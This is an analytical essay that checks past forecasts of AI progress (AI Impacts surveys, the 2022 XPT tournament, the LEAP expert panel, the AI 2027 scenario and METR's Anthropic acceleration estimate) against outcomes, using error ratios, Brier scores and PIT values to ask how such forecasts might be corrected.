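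With straight lines, the uncorrected forecasts still score best, but their lead over the forecasts shortened by a factor of 1.2 is small and depends on one disputed grading. Levermore counted the history essay as unmet, whereas Scott Alexander, a writer and psychiatrist, counted it as met a few months later. If it is counted as met, both versions score 0.224. The record is evidence against a factor as large as 1.5 in either direction, but it isn't enough to distinguish a factor of 1.2 from no correction.

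The extra year that Levermore allowed for feasibility has a similar effect. With straight lines, the forecasts for 5.5 years imply 9.2 milestones, slightly fewer than the ten he counted. The forecasts for 6.5 years imply 11.6, which would make the researchers slightly too optimistic about the pace of AI instead of slightly too pessimistic.

A score of 0.21 is also less good than it sounds, because giving every task the same 29% chance, the average of the straight-line forecasts, would do exactly as well (0.216). The researchers did know something about which tasks would come first, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsens the score. Levermore did this once and got 0.31, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. But their forecasts differed so much from task to task that the confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

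The largest errors were in opposite directions. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. Ten of the 32 tasks involve playing games or controlling robots. The straight-line forecasts imply that about four of these would be feasible by the cut-off, but only poker was. Six tasks involve writing code, essays, explanations or answers to questions. The forecasts imply that fewer than two of these would be feasible, but five were. A constant factor below 1 would improve the forecasts for the second group and worsen those for the first. This grouping is somewhat unfair to the forecasters because it was based on the outcomes, but the gap between the two groups is wide.

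Some of the failures at games may reflect a lack of effort. Nobody has much to gain from a system that beats the best Angry Birds players, but the survey asked whether a leading laboratory could build one within a year if it wanted to. Levermore counted only public achievements and says this probably makes his total too low.

### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

The other half of the 2016 respondents gave probabilities of milestones arriving within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Their median probabilities add up to an expected 12.9 of the 32 milestones. Straight lines through the first group's dates give 18.4 for the same period. The two groups were random halves of the same sample, so at least one was wrong about the total.

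Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in June 2023, lists 11 milestones from the 2016 survey as met, namely Levermore's ten and the history essay. Only two of the other 21 had to become feasible in the next three years for the total to reach 13, and seven for it to reach 18.

Both gradings are too old to settle which group was closer. They list translation, telephone banking and reading aloud like a voice actor as unmet, but later language and speech systems may well have met these milestones. Some milestones already counted as met are also in doubt. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists transcribing noisy speech as met in 2022 and reconstructing a scene from video as met in 2021, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as unmet.

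The near-term forecasts are easier to judge, because a milestone that had missed its forecast date by 2023 will remain late. The first group expected the Angry Birds milestone by 2020 and was 90% sure of it by 2022. Their median date for folding laundry was about the start of 2022. In June 2023, Alexander found that neither milestone had been achieved, so both forecasts were too early unless the tasks were already feasible and no laboratory had demonstrated them. If a robot first folded laundry well enough in mid-2026, the error ratio would be 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

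The 5 km race is different because its median date was 2026 itself. A 2023 verdict of "unmet" therefore can't show whether that forecast was right, and the other group's 30% chance would be reasonable whether or not a robot had won by 2026. The task also requires a two-legged robot to beat the fastest runners through city streets, so people could dispute whether a fast time on a track counts.

The mathematics forecasts look much worse. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey that began among graduate students at MIT, lists ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science announced in August 2026, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem announced in September. Todd warned that formally validating a solution to this Millennium problem could take years. The theorems milestone, however, requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely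 and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Solving a famous problem that people posed long ago does not meet the second condition.

I would therefore mark the theorems milestone as disputed, but no longer as comfortably in the future.

If AI met this milestone in August 2026, the error ratio would be 10/50, or 0.2, and the milestone would have arrived at the first group's 10% date. Putnam problems have known solutions, so a system that can do original research would probably also match the best student entrants. A graded contest paper would be better evidence than this inference. If AI met the Putnam milestone by mid-2026, the error ratio would be 0.29 or less.

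Levermore's test could not have detected such errors. Dividing the theorems forecast by 1.5 moves its 10% date from ten years to 6.7 years, which is still beyond his cut-off, so his rounding gives it the same probability as before. The same is true of the forecasts for the Putnam, writing a best-selling novel and translating a newly discovered language, so a correction could be badly wrong for all four long-range tasks without affecting the 2023 score.

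His verdict is still roughly right for the first six years, when the errors in each direction nearly cancelled. It should not be extended to the distant milestones, which matter most for a forecast of AGI in 2050. If AI has met both mathematics milestones, the ten-year forecasts gave a 5% chance to each of two events that happened, and each error adds about 0.03 to the average Brier score across all 32 tasks. Regrading the full list would show whether the unmet robotics and game milestones still offset these errors.

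### The 2022 survey and ChatGPT

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. Alexander counts six milestones from the 2016 survey as early and six as late, although his table appears to show eight late ones if a delay of half a year counts. For the 2022 survey, he found that nine milestones arrived before the median date and none after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

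However, AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. The program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and Alexander dates the image-classification and Python milestones to 2021. The median forecasts were 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two.

Researchers gave these answers because they did not know what AI could already do or doubted that the question could be so easy, not because they misjudged future progress. Multiplying the answers by a constant factor could not correct them, because the remaining time was already zero and any fraction of five years is more than zero.

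The five milestones that ChatGPT met are a fairer test. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey ended, and Alexander reports that three judges assessed the milestones. Judging by the dates in his table, the five were sorting long lists, answering factual questions, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining a computer's moves in a game. Their median forecasts were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years.

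| Forecast median | Actual wait | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | about 3 months | 0.06 |
| 5 years (two milestones) | about 3 months | 0.05 |
| 9 years | about 3 months | 0.03 |
| 10 years | about 3 months | 0.025 |

Using these ratios to correct the expert panel's AGI median would be a serious misuse of them. It would cut the median from 24 years to between seven and eighteen months. All five milestones arrived with the same product, so they are closer to one surprise than five. Their forecasts were also the ones that failed fastest, and the calculation leaves out the 23 milestones that Alexander's 2022 table lists as still unmet. The whole list would look much less extreme, as the hundred milestones did in the earlier example of censoring.

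Even these five were partly errors about the present, because the survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could build it in less than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey, so the right answer in the summer of 2022 was zero years for all five. As with other underestimates of current systems, a fixed shift corrects this mistake better than a constant factor does.

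Alexander suggests that the two surveys may also differ because researchers give a number that sounds suitable for a hard problem, such as six years, whenever someone asks. In 2016 their median for the history essay was seven years, which turned out to be right. In 2022 it was still about three years, but the actual wait was less than one.

To test this, he compared the median dates for all 32 tasks. The change would be zero if researchers gave the same calendar date both times, and six years if they gave the same number of years from the survey. The median change was three years. The mean was only about one year, because the dates for theorems, the Putnam contest and a best-selling novel moved 29, 24 and 14 years earlier.

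Some of that three-year shift is reasonable. A forecaster who gave dates of 5, 10 and 20 years in 2016, and then learned only that the milestone had not arrived after six, should move the median about two years later, or about one year later if the dates were 5, 10 and 15 years. But such an update doesn't explain why the dates also moved later for tasks that AI had already done, such as poker, where the median moved from 2019 to 2027.

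If forecasters habitually repeated the same number of years whenever they were asked, their past errors would be a poor guide to the size of a correction. The constant factor that best fits the first six years after the 2016 survey is close to 1, while the five ChatGPT milestones suggest 1/20 or less, even though the researchers answered the same questions. The difference comes mostly from how near the milestones were when each survey took place, and nobody knows how near AGI was when the expert panel answered in 2026.

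### Revisions of the date for human-level AI

None of the surveys' main forecasts has an outcome yet. The researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when all occupations would be fully automated. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports the medians for high-level machine intelligence from all four surveys and the median for full automation of occupations from the fourth. The earlier medians for occupations come from Alexander and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

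| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the median date for machine intelligence from the 2022 survey as 2060, not 2059. The dates for the 2016 survey differ by more. The simple median answer to the question about machine intelligence was 40 years, or about 2056, while averaging the curves fitted to individual answers gives 2061.

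Between 2016 and 2024, the median forecast for machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier, to 2042, and the remaining time fell from 45 years to 18. The 2042 date is itself a forecast, so this shift does not measure bias in the 2016 forecast. If 2042 were right, that forecast would have an error ratio of 26/45, or 0.58, not far from the factor of 2/3 used in the comparison of corrections.

But this assumes the newest forecast is correct. If machine intelligence arrived in 2061, the 2016 forecast would be exactly right and the 2024 forecast would have an error ratio of about 2. The revisions are equally consistent with either forecast being right, whereas a graded outcome would rule one of them out.

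Forecasters can also revise their predictions too much. Alexander describes a question about general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The predicted date moved about 20 years earlier after the release of GPT-3, an early language model, then about 15 years later for no clear reason, and then earlier again. Measuring the forecasters' bias from the second revision would have led to the opposite conclusion from measuring it from the first.

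The theorems milestone shows the same problem within the AI Impacts surveys. Its median date moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat, the forecast date was about 2045, 22 years away. Part of that reversal may come from a different way of combining the answers. But if the mathematical results of 2026 count as reaching the milestone, the last revision before them went in the wrong direction.

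A run of revisions in one direction carries some information. People who use the available evidence well should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, and a median should drift slightly later when time passes without an arrival. All three revisions for machine intelligence moved the median earlier. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be one in eight, so the run is weak evidence that the revisions were predictable. The first revision was also only one or two years, and the second accounts for most of the total shift.

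The respondents also changed between surveys. AI Impacts widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, though its authors, quoted by IFLScience, describe the participants as similar and found that 21 of the 32 narrower milestones had also moved earlier. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations, a rate of about 10%. The authors think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that such surveys may attract people unusually optimistic about the field, but neither concern shows how wrong the respondents were.

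### Effects of question wording

The wording of a question can change a forecast much more than eight years of news about AI. In the 2024 survey, the median date for the automation of all occupations was 56 years later than the median for machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines should be able to do every job, so full automation should come no later than machine intelligence. In 2016, respondents who estimated the chance of each milestone within twenty years gave a median of 10% for machine intelligence and 0.01% for the automation of all occupations.

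The choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities also affects forecasts for the narrower tasks, though less consistently. In 2016, the group asked for years gave a median of exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. If wording made no difference, the group asked for probabilities should have given each of those tasks a 50% chance within ten years. Their answers averaged 42%, with seven tasks below 50%, five at 50% and three above. AI Impacts wrote that people consistently gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities, but Levermore disputed "consistently" after finding similarly mixed results in a sample of ten tasks.

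The two groups differed most on milestones that the first group expected soon. The first group gave a 90% chance that AI would answer factual questions better than experts within ten years, while the second group gave 50%. AI had met this milestone by the end of 2022 on both gradings, so the first group's forecast was better. For Angry Birds, both groups gave about 90%, so the outcome doesn't favor either forecast.

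Wording effects show that some forecasts must be wrong, since the same milestone cannot be likely under one description and remote under another, but they do not show which forecasts to correct. If machine intelligence arrives in 2070, the forecast from the 2024 survey's task question was 28 years too early and the forecast from its occupation question was 28 years too late. Moving both earlier would make the first less accurate and the second more accurate, even though the two questions went to the same population in the same month. An estimate of bias therefore applies only to forecasts made with similar wording, and the expert panel's AGI question differs from both survey questions. It concerns occupations, as the survey's occupation question did, but it leaves out most physical work and requires a single system to reach a fixed standard of performance and cost.

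## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the expert panel that followed it

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, which collected individual answers from researchers, the tournament gave 169 people four months to make forecasts, argue about them and revise them. Some were experts in the subjects covered and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a 2025 post by the Forecasting Research Institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

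Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises how the participants did. Four of the outcomes concern AI progress, of which one is a milestone with an arrival date and three are test scores.

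### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

AI systems reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. That was 2.7 years after the tournament closed. According to published accounts, the median forecasts were 2035 for superforecasters and 2030 for domain experts.

| Group | Median remaining time | Error | Error ratio | Probability given to the outcome |
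|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 12.7 years | 10 years too late | 0.21 | 2.3% |
| Domain experts | 7.7 years | 5 years too late | 0.35 | 8.6% |

The remaining times are measured to the middle of each median year. Using the start or end of the year instead would change the error ratios by less than 0.03.

If the 2.3% is the superforecasters' chance of gold by the end of 2025, their PIT value is at most 0.023. It is probably very close to that, because the Olympiad is held once a year, usually in July, so a first gold between August and December is unlikely. But if the 2.3% is the chance of gold in 2025 alone, the PIT value must also include the chances for 2023 and 2024. A lognormal curve that matches the median and the one-year probability gives a total of about 3% for superforecasters. For domain experts the total would be 15% to 20%, so the ambiguity matters much more for them.

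As with the ChatGPT milestones, the Institute could score the Olympiad question so soon only because AI reached that milestone early. Another tournament question may stay open for decades. It asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning the game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for this "advanced AI", with a 5% date of 2035 and a 95% date of 2120. The domain experts' median was 2046, with a 5% date of 2029 and a 95% date of 2100.

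Only nine domain experts answered the advanced AI question, compared with more than thirty superforecasters. If similar numbers answered the Olympiad question, the experts' better median is based on very few people.

### How a score forecast becomes a date forecast

The other three AI questions asked for the best score on a test at a fixed date. Such a question seems to have no arrival date, but it can be turned into one because the best score so far can only rise. Let S(t) be the record at time t. If the record is at least x at time t, then AI must have reached x by time t, and the reverse is also true. So

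P(S(t) ≥ x) = Fₓ(t)

where Fₓ is the cumulative distribution of the date on which AI first reaches x. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that the record will be at least 90% in June 2024 is also giving a 30% chance that AI will reach 90% by June 2024. Likewise, if the median forecast for that month is a score of 80%, then June 2024 is the median arrival date for 80%.

Suppose the question closes at time t\*, the record then stands at x\*, and AI reached x\* at some earlier time y. The tail probability is the chance the forecaster gave to a score of x\* or higher at t\*. The PIT value uses the same curve but stops at y:

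PIT value = Fₓ\*(y) ≤ Fₓ\*(t\*) = tail probability

The tail probability is therefore an upper bound on the PIT value, and the two are equal only if the forecaster assigned zero probability to the score arriving between y and t\*.

A forecast by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt shows the difference. In July 2022, he forecast what the record would be on 30 June 2023 for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the result fell at his 66th percentile, a tail probability of 34%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, set the record. The PIT value is the chance he would have given to reaching that score by March, which can't be more than the 34% he gave to reaching it by the end of June.

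Using the PIT value here would also be unfair to the forecaster, because the milestone is whatever score AI reached. Suppose a year brings exactly one improvement, on a random day and of a random size, and a forecaster knows the odds of both perfectly. Over many such years, the tail probability will average 50%, as it should. The PIT value is the tail probability times the fraction of the year that had passed when the improvement came, so it will average only 25%, and a perfect forecaster will look too pessimistic about progress. For fixed-date questions, the tail probability is the better number to put into a quantile map. The PIT value suits questions like the Olympiad one, where the organisers chose the milestone in advance.

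### The three benchmark scores

The tournament's benchmarks were MATH (free-response problems from mathematics contests), MMLU, and QuALITY (questions about long reading passages). The Institute gives these probabilities for what it calls "the achieved outcomes":

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
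| Average of the three | 12.2% | 30.0% |

With the Olympiad included, the averages fall to 9.7% and 24.6%.

The phrase "achieved outcomes" could refer to a tail or to an interval. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of a MATH score between 85% and 90%, and a 40% chance of a higher one. If the score is 87%, the interval containing it had a probability of only 10%, but the forecast was almost exactly right, because the chance of 87% or more was between 40% and 50%. A low interval probability shows that the outcome was hard to predict precisely, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the PIT value.

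The figures are probably tail probabilities, because the Institute uses them as evidence that participants underestimated AI, which would make little sense if they were probabilities for intervals. Steinhardt's account of the same tournament allows a rough check, because it gives the AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%. On a bell curve through those two points, a 21.4% tail starts at a score of about 87%. That score is plausible for 2024, since a commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that GPT-4 had already reached 84.3% in August 2023. GPT-4 used a code interpreter, however, which the rules of Steinhardt's own forecasting question did not allow.

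The closing date is also uncertain. Steinhardt wrote that tournament participants forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, but the Institute's 2025 posts describe the benchmark forecasts as predictions for June 2025. The check above works only if Steinhardt is right about the year.

Treated as upper-tail probabilities, all six are between 5% and 50%, so every score was above both groups' medians but none exceeded either group's 95th percentile. In August 2023, Steinhardt had used Metaculus forecasts to estimate the chance that the 2024 results would exceed the 95th percentiles. His estimates were about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for AI experts. He suspected that the experts' distributions were too narrow. The benchmark results don't confirm that, although the experts did unevenly on related questions, assigning 43.5% to the QuALITY result and 8.6% to the Olympiad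 result.

Part of the superforecasters' error on MATH was about how well AI performed when they made their forecasts. A model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, in July 2022, and Steinhardt attributes the low forecasts to the superforecasters' failure to predict it. Their first-stage 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, so they gave at most a 5% chance of AI passing that score by then. The record was 69.6% by June 2023, so their PIT value for the date AI passed 55% was below 0.05. The superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially before the tournament closed.

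Steinhardt's own project shows the risk of correcting next year's forecasts by last year's error. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind, which predicted a record of 12.7% on MATH in mid-2022. The actual record was 50.3%. A year later, the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. Metaculus did about as well. Raising either forecast to correct for the 2022 error would have made it less accurate on MATH. Hypermind's second-year forecast range included the MATH result, but its MMLU forecast was badly off.

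Sarma and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating. The researchers' improvement may partly reflect a change in how they gave their forecasts. Steinhardt based his poor opinion of the experts in the first year on informal conversations, whereas in the second year the experts gave formal probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be right.

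### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The same tournament shows that its participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected much faster progress on climate technology than actually occurred:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

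For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups therefore gave at least a 50% chance that these milestones would arrive by 2024, but the milestones did not. A correction that moved every date earlier would have increased the errors for these two technologies.

Domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their advantage on AI may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

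Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking medians of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Institute found no evidence that the medians beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone correcting a near-term AI forecast should check whether a trend line does better than the corrected forecast.

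Accuracy on these questions is a poor guide to forecasts for later in the century. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Some of the long-range answers also contradicted each other. Hadshar notes that in a survey after the tournament, the experts' median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. A cumulative distribution cannot fall over time, so no correction that preserves the order of the probabilities could make both answers right.

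### Early results from the expert panel

LEAP, the expert panel behind the AGI forecast, also makes forecasts with much nearer deadlines. In its fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026).

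Under the rule for converting scores into dates, the experts' median arrival date for a score of 33% was the end of 2030, five years away. If GPT-5.2 reached that score within about a month of the survey's close, the error ratio is about 0.02, which is more extreme than any of the ratios from the ChatGPT milestones. The ratio is this extreme in large part because the score is based on so few problems.

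A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the score came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The reader argued that the jump from one problem to five therefore exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved.

Chance also affects the best score on a set of 15 problems, where the median forecast of 14% amounts to about two correct answers. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more right, a score of at least 33%, about 5% of the time. If ten such models each made an independent attempt, there would be an almost 40% chance that at least one would score that high. That figure is too high for real models, which tend to fail on the same hard problems, but the best score among many models will always include some luck.

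The problem set also changes over time, and the Institute acknowledges that scores on later sets may be lower. The forecasting question counts the best score on any set, so it will still resolve at 33% or higher. The low forecast was therefore wrong about how the question would resolve, but this is weaker evidence that forecasters misjudged programming ability.

A second comparison uses METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success. The survey that asked about AGI also asked what this horizon would be by the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. The starting point on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast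 for the end of the year and slightly below the medians of the other two groups.

The question stays open until the end of December, so the outcome is not yet known. The record can only rise from 3.1 hours, but the median expert will be exactly right if it ends at 3.4. Todd dates the crossing of three hours to April, so some of the surprise was about a system that already existed.

Each median score is also a point on the median path of the record, so the two horizon questions can be checked against each other. The table gives the doubling times that would connect those points if each date in the second column means the end of that year.

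| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

All three groups' answers imply an abrupt slowdown at the start of 2027. Some panelists may expect one, but it seems more likely that people think differently when asked for the score at a given date than when asked for the date of a given score, much as the AI Impacts respondents did when the format of a question changed. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo uses, the horizon would pass eight hours in February 2027.

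If that happened, the experts' forecasts for the end of 2026 would have been only moderately too low, but their dates for eight-hour tasks would have been almost four years too late. A correction based on the near-term scores would miss most of the error in the dates.

Some recent forecasts of benchmark scores were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a different survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. The median forecast for OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch called this "fairly close" when it believed the best score was 66.3%, but it later revised that score to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

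## Forecasts that expected faster progress: AI 2027 and company leaders

Superforecasters and AI researchers mostly gave dates that were too late for the mathematics and language milestones AI has reached since 2022. A smaller group expected much faster progress, and until late 2026 their main error seemed to be giving dates that were too early. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It also includes figures for test scores, computing power and company finances along the way, so people can check the scenario's pace before the main events are due.

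### Pace relative to the scenario

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that has itself graded the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.5 means progress was half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario predicted a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that until October. The growth took about six months instead of two or three, so it happened at between a third and a half of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted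 $18 billion.

The group sorted 15 such predictions into categories and averaged the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, and the group reported it as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule and which it considers less informative about AI capabilities. That reason is sensible, but the reported figure still depends heavily on a judgement about how to weight the predictions.

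Some of the individual scores are ambiguous too. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this score is low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. A pace multiplier counts this as slow progress, though it is another error about the present.

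### Turning a pace into a date

If progress runs at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, everything takes 1/p times as long, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025:

corrected date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / p

This is a constant factor of 1/p on the remaining time, or the log-time rule with b equal to 1.

| Pace | Constant factor | Full coding automation (scenario: start of 2027) | Superintelligence (scenario: end of 2027) |
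|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.54 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | 1.43 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | 1.33 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | 1.11 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The AI Futures Project expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, so its model put the same two events in mid-2028 and mid-2030 rather than on the dates in the 65% row.

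The factor of 1.33 applies only to time counted from April 2025. At a 75% pace, it puts coding automation in August 2027. In mid-August 2026, that was about two and a half times as far away as the scenario's own date, which was four and a half months away. Multiplying those four and a half months by 1.33 would give February 2027, which is too early because it leaves out the delay that had built up over the previous 16 months.

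The 75% figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which estimated the pace at 70% to 90% in August. If the two averages are comparable, the rise from 65% at the end of 2025 to 75% in August means that progress in between ran at about 87% of the scenario's pace. But the group had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, and some of the predictions about computing power, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions were counted.

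The new list also included a survey measure of public interest in AI, for which the scenario's prediction was furthest off. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's group conceded that this measure perhaps did not belong in the average, since public attention does not change how fast AI progresses. Leaving it out would have raised the pace and made the corrected dates earlier.

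### A scenario date is not a median

In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were later. The mode and median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, the expert panel's fitted curve peaks in 2039, about 13 years out, but its median is 2050.

This difference can reverse the direction of a correction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than full coding automation, was 2030 when he helped write the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, coding automation would arrive in December 2027, almost a year later than in the scenario but more than two years before Lifland's median. Multiplying his median remaining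 time by 1.54 (1/0.65) would move his median to 2033, even though the same grading suggests that 2030 was already too late.

The group's medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
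| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both forecasters moved their medians later during 2025, when progress seemed slower than in the scenario, then moved their dates earlier in 2026. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would happen by April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070. They share a model and much of their evidence, but a single correction factor that suited one distribution would be badly wrong for the other.

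The pace multiplier had little influence on the August forecast. Kokotajlo relied mainly on three extrapolations, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the third starts from a speed-up of 2 and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. He thinks a company could do without human programmers at a speed-up of 20. To reach that, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The scenario at 75% pace gave an earlier date, so Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier.

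### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Three months later, the forecasts changed much more. METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much its models were speeding up its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

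The main numerical evidence is an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't cover every choice in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A milestone that any company can reach depends on the whole field, so the 1.4 estimate deserves attention alongside the headline 1.9. But it may be too low, because METR had access to unreleased models only from Anthropic.

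METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said the size of the speed-up was hard to state. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too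 much".

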